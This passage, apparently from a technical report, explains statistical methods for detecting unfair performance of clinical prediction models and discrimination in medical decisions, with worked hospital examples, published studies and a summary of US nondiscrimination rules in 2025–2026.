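| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means that the best model is not guaranteed to meet the condition, though it could by coincidence. If two shifts occur together, only a model that uses the patient's group as an input is guaranteed to meet sufficiency, and no model is guaranteed to meet separation.

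The best model is therefore guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only under label shift, and only if group is not one of its inputs. Even then, satisfying equalized odds doesn't show that a model is good, because a bad model that ignores group also satisfies it. Adding group as an input improves a model's predictions in every case except covariate shift. If the groups have very different characteristics, the model can infer group from those characteristics, so adding it makes little difference.

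### When the data leave people out

These results assume that the data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. At these rates, a true risk of 20% in both groups would appear as 13.5% in the first and 7.2% in the second. A model that predicted these figures could pass every calibration check on the selected data and still underestimate everyone's risk, especially in the second group.

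Selection distorts comparisons between groups less when it depends only on the outcome. In another simulation, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, regardless of group. A true risk of 20% would then appear as 33% in both groups, so both estimates would be too high by the same amount. If selection depends only on group and on characteristics the model uses, the best model that also uses group as an input stays calibrated. Intensive-care data probably do not meet this condition, since admission can depend on unrecorded aspects of illness.

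### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the usual comparison with a *weighted evaluation*. The analyst chooses a control variable $C$, such as the score, and weights the whole population so that $C$ has the same distribution as in one group, $a$. The test statistic is

$$T_a = \underbrace{E[m(Y,R) \mid X=a]}_{\text{performance in group } a} - \underbrace{\frac{E[w\,m(Y,R)]}{E[w]}}_{\text{weighted performance in everyone}}, \qquad w = P(X=a \mid C),$$

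where $m$ is the performance measure. For sensitivity, both averages cover only the people who had the outcome.

In the invented hospital, minority patients make up 500 of the 3,000 patients with a score of 2%, 300 of the 1,600 with a score of 10% and 200 of the 400 with a score of 30%. The weights are 0.17, 0.19 and 0.50. After weighting, the 60, 160 and 120 deaths at these scores count as 10, 30 and 60, so the weighted sensitivity is 90 out of 100. This equals the minority's sensitivity, so $T_a$ is zero and the different mix of scores explains the whole difference.

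If $T_a$ is not zero, the group is still associated with the score or the outcome among people with the same value of $C$. The procedure therefore tests *conditional independence*, with the null hypothesis $\{R,Y\} \perp X \mid C$. Controlling for the score tests sufficiency, and controlling for the outcome tests separation. If the model does not use the group as an input, controlling for all its inputs tests whether similar patients in the two groups have the same risk.

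The weights always lie between 0 and 1, so no single patient can dominate the estimate, as can happen with some of the methods described earlier. However, passing the test that controls for characteristics does not mean the model is good, because under covariate shift a model that scored patients at random would pass it.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method in seven simulated settings, each with 50,000 training records and 20,000 test records. The results generally matched the theory. That is reassuring about the method, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work on hospital data, because the simulations were built to satisfy the assumptions.

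They also used Californian census data to predict which of 950,197 workers had an income above $50,000 and which of 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share with the higher income ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of White people, and the share with public insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people. Adding race or ethnicity to the model improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups but made little difference to the income predictions. The recorded characteristics also explained more of the performance differences between groups for income than for insurance. Such differences can therefore need different explanations even when the outcomes come from the same survey, so a hospital cannot assume that one explanation covers all its models.

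### A model that did better in Black patients

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC was 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients (p = 0.004), although Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 patients.

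They suspected that the Black patients were easier to rank because their risks varied more. When they matched each Black patient with one or two similar White patients, the AUROC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. They conclude that patients' characteristics can explain much of the gap. That seems a little strong, because matching removed only about 30% to 45% of it. The difference also lost significance partly because matching left far fewer White patients.

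The mix of patients also affects other measures, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predictions. In *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, the score was 0.12 for all patients and 0.20 for those with severe kidney disease. The outcome occurred after 17% of all visits and 42% of visits by patients with severe kidney disease. Predicting each group's average rate for every visit would give errors of 0.14 and 0.24, so the model's higher error for patients with severe kidney disease is not by itself a sign of serious failure.

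A difference in the mix of risks between patient groups cannot explain a calibration gap in a well-fitted model. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* found a gap of 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black intensive-care patients, but its audit did not correct for multiple testing.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The checks so far assume that the model predicts the right outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The model predicted costs as a proxy for need. But *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

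Suppose each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year for a majority patient and $1,500 for a minority patient who has less access to care. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give the same score, $6,000, to a majority patient with three illnesses and a minority patient with four. It would be calibrated for cost in both groups but would still underestimate the minority patient's need. No test that uses cost as the outcome could detect this problem.

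The real model showed this pattern. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients the model rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Using a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally healthy.

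The choice of outcome also matters when judging possible replacements. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reanalysed the case to see whether another model could be both fairer and more accurate. Its conclusion changed when it measured accuracy in predicting cost instead of illness.

Recorded illness is also an imperfect measure of need, because some people never get a diagnosis. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two models for choosing which people without a recorded diagnosis of diabetes should have a blood test, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on blood-test results. When each model chose 10% of all these people for testing, the one trained on blood-test results found 89% of the undiagnosed cases among non-white people, compared with 32% for the one trained on diagnoses. Both models found the same share of undiagnosed cases among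 white people.

The improvement came mostly from testing many more non-white people, 74% of them instead of 26%. About 3% of those selected had diabetes-range results, hardly more than the 2.6% among all non-white people without a diagnosis. With the better outcome data, more tests went to the group with more undiagnosed disease, but the model was still poor at identifying which people in that group had it.

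Adding inputs to a model can make its errors worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) found that adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses worsened its predictions of actual diabetes, probably because uninsured people are diagnosed less often and the model learns to treat them as healthier. Allowing the chance of diagnosis to differ between groups improved the predictions, but the analyst needs outside knowledge to set those chances.

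### Chest X-rays

In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that models reading chest X-rays underdiagnosed patients from under-served populations. Critics replied that errors in the labels and differences in the mix of patients could explain part of the gap.

Label errors can make a model that performs equally well in two groups seem to underdiagnose one of them. Suppose a model detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If the labels are correct in the majority group, its measured sensitivity there is 80%. But if 20 of every 100 minority patients labelled as ill are really healthy, the model will flag 64 of the 80 who are ill and two of the 20 who are not, so its measured sensitivity will be only 66%.

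Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found a different pattern for enlarged hearts in a dataset of 223,228 X-rays. Sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for White patients (60% against 43%), and so was the false-positive rate (11% against 6%). The AUROC was almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85. We can infer from the published accuracy figures that about 21% of Black patients' images and 14% of White patients' images were labelled "enlarged heart". The higher rate of disease among Black patients could produce both differences, as in the invented hospital, though label errors could also contribute.

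Sensitivity also varied with how staff took the image. It was 59% when the X-rays passed from back to front and 46% when they passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart. If more patients in one group are too ill to stand for the first kind of image, the model could seem to perform worse for that group. Bissoto and colleagues add that differences between the sexes often reflect tubes and other support devices. These results don't refute the 2021 finding, which concerned underdiagnosis more broadly, but an analyst has to rule out such explanations before blaming a model's response to race or sex.

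### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A model accepts every Black man and White woman and rejects every Black woman and White man. Because it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, an audit of either attribute alone would find no disparity. This is an extreme interaction between race and sex, and Kearns and colleagues call the problem *fairness gerrymandering*.

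An audit cannot require equal rates in every conceivable set of people. Any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a collection of sets that simple rules can describe, and require for each set $g$ that

$$P(g) \times \big|\,\text{acceptance rate in } g - \text{overall acceptance rate}\,\big| \le \gamma.$$

For Black women in the example, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by group size keeps tiny groups from failing by chance, but it also makes serious harm to a small group easy to miss. A 50-point gap affecting 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap affecting half of them.

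Finding the worst set amounts to a prediction problem. If a rule based on protected attributes predicts the model's decisions well enough, the acceptance rate is unusual either among people who fit the rule or among those who don't. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve this problem in every case, even for simple combinations of attributes. But ordinary machine-learning methods often work well enough in practice, and they used one to train a model with similar false-positive rates across sets defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime.

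*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently, applies the same idea to risk scores. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated for every group of patients in a chosen collection. The hospital's model is calibrated for minority patients as a whole, and 30 of the 300 with a score of 10% die. But if half of those 300 are older and have a death rate of 14%, while the younger half have a rate of 6%, the model is not calibrated for either half.

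These violations also occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for correcting unfairness often equalize results for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

### Searching for patients on whom a model fails

Other searches include clinical characteristics as well as protected attributes. A simple version, in *A deep learning ECG model*, tests whether each recorded diagnosis is unusually common or rare among misclassified patients. A more elaborate method, AFISP, comes from Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. It has five steps:

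1. Choose the characteristics that may define a subgroup and the lowest acceptable performance.
2. Estimate the model's expected error for patients with each combination of characteristics.
3. Gather the patients with the highest expected errors, and find the largest such set in which performance is below the limit.
4. Train simple rules, each with up to three characteristics, to distinguish patients in this set from everyone else.
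5. Test the model's performance in the subgroup that each rule describes, correct for multiple testing and discard small differences.

The researchers applied this to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 admissions and 91 characteristics. The model's overall AUROC was 0.986, but AFISP found 13 subgroups in which it was significantly below the limit of 0.944. The lowest was 0.81, among 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. An exhaustive search of 34,716 simpler combinations of characteristics found 748 subgroups, including all 13, though many overlapped. On simulated data, the exhaustive search found a planted subgroup in 95% of trials, compared with 83% for AFISP, but it became far slower as the number of characteristics grew.

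Many of the 13 subgroups consist of very ill patients, such as those with sepsis or respiratory failure. Ranking patients is harder when nearly all of them are at high risk, so part of the drop may be unavoidable. But adding training data from the worst subgroup improved the model's AUROC there, so the hospital could fix at least some of the drop. The characteristics included age and sex but not race, and the researchers could not test the subgroups in other hospital networks.

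If staff successfully treat the patients a model flags, the model will seem to have exaggerated their risk. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, therefore estimate what would have happened without the treatment. They then repeatedly split patients by the characteristic most strongly related to the remaining prediction errors, as long as each split passes a significance test. When simulated predictions were perfectly calibrated, the method made a false split in 4.8% of datasets with 1,000 patients.

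Neher and Wolfson tried their method on six models that predict mortality after a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a trial. The models had similar overall AUROCs, between 0.78 and 0.82, but one underestimated the risk for a subgroup of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Neher and Wolfson call their method an "unfairness tree" but stress that a difference in performance is not necessarily unfair. The treatment adjustment also assumes no unmeasured confounding, which is more plausible in a randomized trial than in ordinary care.

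Bissoto and colleagues grouped X-rays by their visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across subgroups defined by recorded characteristics. This comparison makes the search look better than it is, because the worst cluster consisted mainly of images that the model had classified as positive. Grouping such images together almost guarantees high sensitivity and low specificity, which were 98% and 2% in this cluster.

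Another, more informative cluster contained many images with pacemakers, which suggested that the model was using the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised the average of its sensitivity and specificity on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, too few to be confident that an improvement of this size is real.

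## From a subgroup disparity to a finding of discrimination

When a gap turns out to be large in one subgroup, people often conclude that someone is discriminating against those patients. Suppose the director of the invented hospital finds such a gap among older emergency patients with chest pain and breathlessness, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. Doctors order a scan for 60% of the majority patients in this subgroup but only 40% of the minority patients. To conclude that the doctors discriminate, the director needs several premises:

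1. The groups are alike in everything that legitimately bears on the decision to scan.
2. The hospital's records measure need equally well in both groups.
3. Patients of both groups entered the data in the same way.
4. The gap is not due to chance or to a search for the largest gap.
5. If the director judges the doctors by what their scans find, the average result reveals how high a risk they required before ordering one.

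Selection could create this gap if minority patients with mild symptoms came to the emergency department because they had no family doctor. Similar selection may have occurred in the intensive-care studies. The gap could also arise by chance if the director looked at dozens of subgroups. The other premises can fail even in large and complete datasets.

### Adjusting for too little or too much

Suppose the doctors scan 90% of patients who have a swollen leg, a common sign of a clot, and 30% of those without one, regardless of ethnicity. If half of the majority patients and one in six of the minority patients have a swollen leg, the scan rates are 60% and 40%. If the records don't mention swollen legs, the director may mistake this gap for discrimination, an example of *omitted-variable bias*.

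Adjusting for everything in the records, the obvious remedy, can hide a real problem. Suppose instead that the doctors scan 80% of patients who bring a letter from a family doctor and 20% of those who do not, although the letter has nothing to do with the risk of a clot. If two-thirds of majority patients and one-third of minority patients bring a letter, the scan rates are again 60% and 40%. There is no gap among patients with a letter or among those without one, so an analyst who adjusts for the letter will report equal treatment, even though a pointless rule produces the whole gap. This is called included-variable bias.

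The scan rates cannot distinguish these two situations, but the scan results can. Doctors will find more clots in patients with swollen legs, and no more in patients with letters. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, use this idea in a method called *risk-adjusted regression*. For the hospital, it would have three steps:

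1. Use everything in the records, including ethnicity, to estimate each patient's risk $\mu$, the probability that a scan would find a clot.
2. Compare the groups' scan rates at the same estimated risk, using the regression
$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{scan}) = \theta_{\text{group}} + g(\mu),$$
where $g$ is a curve that describes how scanning rises with risk.
3. Calculate how much the answer could change if doctors also acted on something that nobody recorded.

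The second step removes the gap caused by a swollen leg, because a swollen leg raises the risk. The gap caused by the letter remains, since the letter does not affect the risk, and minority patients have 0.44 times the odds of a scan.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk a person they suspected of carrying a weapon, so the decision had a clear aim and a recorded result. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to those of White pedestrians.

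| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for everything gives the smallest gap because the records include items such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon. Adjusting for risk alone gives a larger gap than no adjustment because the White pedestrians officers stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians). The gaps also persisted when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

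Even a gap that remains after this adjustment does not show that officers acted on race. Jung and colleagues simulated a version of the data in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of a frisk at the same level of risk, and Hispanic pedestrians 1.7 times, because the simulated frisks depended on factors that predicted risk poorly. The family doctor's letter can produce a gap in the same way.

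The average can also hide variation between people at different levels of risk. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they did the reverse. Which group seems worse off overall therefore depends on how the analyst weights the levels of risk. A subgroup analysis is useful here because it shows that neither group is frisked more often at every level.

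In medicine, the method suits diagnostic tests best, because their aim is to find disease. It is less suitable for admission to intensive care, where the patients most likely to die are not always those who would benefit most. Another limitation is that the hospital has results only for the patients it scans. If doctors scan minority patients only when they look very ill in ways that nobody records, a model trained on those scans will overestimate the risk of unscanned minority patients, and the adjusted gap will look larger than it is.

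### When an instrument works less well for one group

Adjusting for risk does not help if the records misstate risk for one group, just as a model that predicts cost can misstate need. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the blood's oxygen saturation without a blood sample, can introduce this kind of error. Tests of arterial blood are more accurate, and they sometimes show a dangerously low oxygen level despite a reassuring oximeter reading, which doctors call *hidden hypoxaemia*. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients.

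Suppose the hospital gives extra oxygen to anyone with a reading below 92%, and the device reads two points too high for minority patients but correctly for majority patients. A majority patient whose true level is 91% gets oxygen, but a minority patient with the same level has a reading of 93% and does not. An audit that compares patients with equal readings would find no difference in treatment.

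Later research asked whether such errors change what doctors do. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, studied invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They separated the pathway through oxygen measurements, $O$, from the one through other measurements after admission, $W$, such as laboratory results and temperature. With 1 for Black and 0 for White, their effect is

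$$E[Y_1] - E\big[Y_{1,\,O_{0,W_1}}\big].$$

The second term describes patients who are treated as Black in every respect except that they have the oxygen measurements of White patients whose other results are the same. The table shows the estimated effects, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | eICU database, 37,222 admissions across the US | MIMIC-IV database, 4,897 admissions in Boston |
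|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 percentage points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of first ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on whether patients were ventilated is tiny, with about two fewer Black patients ventilated per 1,000 in one database and five fewer in the other. The effect on how long ventilation lasted is larger, especially in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may use information besides oxygen levels when deciding whether to ventilate. They also found that ignoring the other measurements, as some earlier work did, could exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

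The intervals look much too narrow. Even a simple ventilation rate of 50% in 4,897 admissions would have an interval of about 1.4 percentage points on either side, compared with 0.1 here. Some error cancels when subtracting one average from another, but probably not that much. Zhang and colleagues calculated each effect in 500 random resamples of the data and reported the mean. If their intervals describe the uncertainty of that mean instead of the variation between resamples, the correct intervals would be about 22 times as wide, and all four would include zero. The longer ventilation in Boston would then be worth investigating but not yet established.

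The effect also includes more than the device's errors, because $O$ contains the true oxygen level from the blood test as well as the reading and the difference between them. If Black and White patients with similar other results had different true levels, the effect would include that gap too. The estimate requires that no unmeasured factor affect both the oxygen measurements and the other results. This is hard to believe, since badly damaged lungs would affect both.

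The study could include only patients who had an arterial blood test. Doctors might be less likely to order one after a reassuring reading from the device, so the patients with the most misleading readings may be missing from the data.

Subgroup results give some support to the idea that device errors matter. In both databases, the pathway was associated with longer ventilation for Black patients when the reading was 90–95% and the true level was 10 to 20 points lower, which is where hidden hypoxaemia would do most harm. But other combinations of reading and true level showed the opposite association, and some contained few patients. Longer ventilation also doesn't necessarily mean worse care. It could reflect late treatment or, as Zhang and colleagues mention, differences in care at the end of life.

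### Judging decisions by their results

A *benchmark test* compares how often doctors scan each group, and it depends heavily on the groups having similar risk. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of the decisions instead, which is called an *outcome test*. If scans find a clot in 15% of scanned minority patients and 10% of scanned majority patients, doctors seem to scan minority patients only when they are surer of finding a clot. The great advantage of this test is that the analyst does not need to know everything the doctors knew.

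An outcome test averages results over all the patients who qualify for treatment, but the doctors' standard is reflected in the patients who only just qualify. This is the problem of infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate it with a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other 64% do. The bank applies the same threshold to both groups, but an outcome test would suggest that it demands more of the group that repays more often. The repayment rates differ only because that group's borrowers tend to be further above the threshold.

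*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (Pierson, 2020) gives a medical example in which people without symptoms have a 5% chance of having COVID-19. Those with symptoms have a 50% chance if they are White and a 75% chance if they are Black. If doctors test everyone whose chance is above 10%, they test everyone with symptoms and nobody else. The tests are positive for 50% of White patients and 75% of Black patients, which would wrongly suggest that Black patients must meet a higher standard to be tested.

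Dividing patients into subgroups helps an outcome test if everyone in a subgroup has nearly the same risk and that risk is close to the threshold, because the average patient is then much like one who only just qualifies. In Pierson's example, however, looking only at patients with symptoms would leave the misleading gap unchanged. Searching for the subgroup with the largest difference in results could make the test more misleading, because the search would favour subgroups in which the compared groups' risks differ most, even if doctors applied the same standard to everyone.

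### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, propose a *threshold test*, which tries to estimate the standard directly. They developed it for police searches of cars. In their model, each driver has some probability of carrying drugs, weapons or other contraband, and officers search the car if that probability exceeds a threshold. The share of drivers searched is the share above the threshold, and the success rate is the average probability among those searched.

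For each race and police department, the data therefore provide two numbers, but the model has three unknowns: the average risk, the spread of risk and the threshold. To make the problem solvable, Simoiu and colleagues assume that race and department contribute separately to the risk. For the average risk $\phi_{rd}$ of race $r$ in department $d$,

$$\operatorname{logit}\phi_{rd} = \phi_r + \phi_d,$$

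and they use a similar sum for the logarithm of the number that controls the spread. With 100 departments and three racial groups, there are 600 observed rates. The model has 300 thresholds but needs only 204 numbers to describe all the distributions of risk.

This is an assumption of no interaction between race and place on the log-odds scale. The threshold test needs subgroups, here departments, and can estimate a separate threshold for each. But if the racial difference in risk varies between departments, that variation may wrongly appear as a difference in thresholds. Jung and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the threshold test, warn that its results depend partly on the form of the model and on the assumptions analysts make before seeing the data.

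Pierson adapted the threshold test to COVID-19 testing in Indiana, using each county's test results up to 16 August 2020. In most counties, the estimated thresholds were higher for Black and Hispanic people than for White people, meaning that they had to be more likely to have COVID-19 before they got a test. Positivity rates showed the same pattern, but less consistently.

The data had serious gaps. In the median county, ethnicity was known for only about half of the cases and tests. Indiana reported race and ethnicity separately, so Pierson estimated the numbers for non-Hispanic White people by assuming the two were unrelated. Pierson reached the same overall conclusion after processing the data in two other ways. But no particular person sets the threshold for testing here. People who live far from a testing site or cannot take time off work may wait until they are quite sick to get a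 test, and that would appear in the model as a high threshold. The result is good evidence of unequal access to tests, but much weaker evidence that anyone refused tests to minority patients.

### When the benchmark and outcome tests agree

Gaebler and Goel prove that, under one condition, the benchmark and outcome tests cannot both be wrong in the same direction. So if doctors scan minority patients less often and those scans find clots more often, the doctors must hold minority patients to a higher threshold. They call this combination of the two tests the *robust outcome test*.

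The condition concerns how risk is distributed in each group. Let $f_1(r)$ and $f_0(r)$ describe how common each level of risk $r$ is among minority and majority patients. The *monotone likelihood ratio property* requires the ratio

$$\frac{f_1(r)}{f_0(r)}$$

either never to fall or never to rise as $r$ increases. In other words, as we look at riskier and riskier patients, the minority's share of them must keep moving in one direction (or stay the same).

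The proof starts by supposing that doctors do *not* hold minority patients to a higher threshold, and considers two cases:

- **Minority patients have the higher average risk.** Under the condition, at least as large a share of them lies above any given threshold. Giving them an equal or lower threshold can only add to that share, so doctors cannot scan them less often.
- **Minority patients have the lower average risk.** Under the condition, the average risk above any given threshold is no higher for them than for majority patients. A lower threshold would add patients with even lower risks, so scans cannot find clots in them more often.

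If both signs of discrimination are present, the thresholds for the two groups must differ. The analyst does not need to know which group has the higher risk to draw this conclusion. A more general version of the proof covers doctors who do not follow an exact threshold, as long as they respond to risk in similar ways for both groups.

The condition can fail when doctors can judge risk more precisely in one group. Suppose 10% of patients in each group have a clot. Doctors have full medical histories for the majority patients and can tell which half have a 2% risk and which half have an 18% risk. They have no histories for the minority patients, so each of them seems to have a 10% risk. If doctors scan everyone whose estimated risk is above 8%, they scan half of the majority patients and find clots in 18% of those scanned, and they scan all of the minority patients and find clots in 10%. Both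 tests suggest that majority patients face a higher threshold, but the threshold is 8% for both groups.

The results would also be identical if doctors required a 9% risk for minority patients and 8% for majority patients. The robust test would then identify the wrong group as the victim. Simoiu and colleagues construct a similar pair of cases with smooth distributions. Police search rates and success rates are the same in both cases, but officers discriminate against opposite groups.

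Simoiu and colleagues thought such cases were quite ordinary. Gaebler and Goel describe the condition as relatively mild, although Goel worked on both papers. They checked it in data on lending, law graduates' chances of passing the bar exam, reoffending and police searches, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on these data, the robust test was nearly always right when it gave an answer. But none of the four examples comes from medicine. Hospitals often know less about patients who have no family doctor or who need an interpreter, and this kind of difference can make the condition fail. Relying on the robust test in a hospital would be risky without checking how well doctors can judge risk in each group.

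Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. The signs are reversed for searches because people want to avoid them. More frequent searches and a lower success rate suggest discrimination against a group. Both signs were present for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, we would expect both signs in about 14 agencies for each group. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against White people relative to Black people.

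Separating the agencies also makes the results easier to interpret. Two hospitals might each apply one threshold to everyone, 5% in one and 20% in the other. If most minority patients go to the stricter hospital, they could have fewer scans and more positive results in the combined data, even though no doctor treats the groups differently. Comparing patients within each hospital would avoid mistaking this pattern for discrimination. But if the director compares dozens of small subgroups, chance alone will produce the same pattern in some of them.

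### Why the absence of a gap does not show fairness

Each of these premises can also fail in a way that hides unfair treatment. For example, equal scan rates are suspicious if minority patients are more likely to have a clot, because doctors who applied the same threshold to everyone would normally scan a larger share of minority patients.

Equal results can be just as misleading. Suppose doctors scan majority patients with a risk of at least 10% but require 20% from minority patients:

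| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 100, all scanned | 100, none scanned |
| Higher-risk patients | 100 with a 40% risk, all scanned | 100 with a 25% risk, all scanned |
| Scans that find a clot | 50 of 200 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

An outcome test would find no difference, although doctors scan every majority patient with a 10% risk and no minority patient with the same risk. The scan rates differ, but a defender of the hospital could correctly say that minority patients have a lower average risk. The robust test would be inconclusive. Gaebler and Goel stress that such a result can mean either that there is no discrimination or that the test missed it.

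A gap in the minority's favour is no more reassuring. In the pneumonia example, minority patients had a lower death rate in intensive care even when slower treatment was killing some of them. A subgroup analysis can uncover some hidden problems, such as harm to one subgroup offset by a benefit to another, but not a problem that affects every subgroup's records in the same way, as a faulty oximeter might.

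### Unequal treatment and unjustified effects

Suppose the director confirms that the rule about letters causes the gap in scans. The rule then seems to be a case of disparate impact, which requires no intent, because it reduces minority patients' access to scans and does not help to find clots. It is not disparate treatment if the doctors look only at the letter and never at ethnicity.

The American case that established the idea, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), was very similar. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees but had little to do with how well people did the job. The Supreme Court found the rule unlawful without finding that the company had meant to discriminate.

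The statistical method should match the legal question. Analysts looking for disparate treatment usually start by adjusting for everything in the records, though Jung and colleagues note that courts typically want other evidence of intent as well. For disparate impact, it is better to adjust only for what justifies the decision, such as the risk of a clot. But adjusting for everything can hide deliberate discrimination too. When American lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, an analysis that adjusted for neighbourhood would have missed the discrimination.

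US health care has a specific rule about tools that support clinical decisions, section 92.210 of Title 45 of the federal regulations. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), it covers both automated and non-automated tools, and has three parts:

- Hospitals and other covered organizations must not discriminate through their use of these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
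- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties took effect in May 2025. They would not cover an oximeter or a model that predicts cost without using race, because neither has race as an input. Only the general ban could apply to these tools. The rule does not prescribe a statistical test or specify how large a gap between groups would be a problem. A related section bans discrimination based on any combination of the characteristics, so harm confined to Black women, for example, would count.

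The section was still in the regulations on 16 July 2026. In June, the US health department announced that a court had struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule, but those parts concerned an expanded definition of sex discrimination (HHS, 2026).

The bigger change came on 23 July, when a rule ended disparate-impact liability under the department's Title VI regulations, on which the 2024 rule partly relies. The Department of Justice (2025) had already cut back its own Title VI regulations. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the July change took effect immediately, without a public comment period. KFF's October policy brief, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), also treats it as final.

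In late 2026, section 92.210 appears to remain in force, since the July announcement did not include it among the changes. But it now seems much harder to use against a tool that unintentionally harms a racial group, because the Title VI regulations no longer ban such effects. The section does not mention intent, so courts could still disagree about how far it reaches. The change to Title VI concerns race, colour and national origin, and does not itself alter the standards for age or disability.

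HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities under the new policy, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A gap in one subgroup could therefore help start or support a case, but investigators would have to rule out innocent explanations and then show why the hospital acted as it did. State law may go further, since the federal rule leaves stronger state protections in place. In 2019, Jung and colleagues named Illinois and California as states with broader disparate-impact laws.
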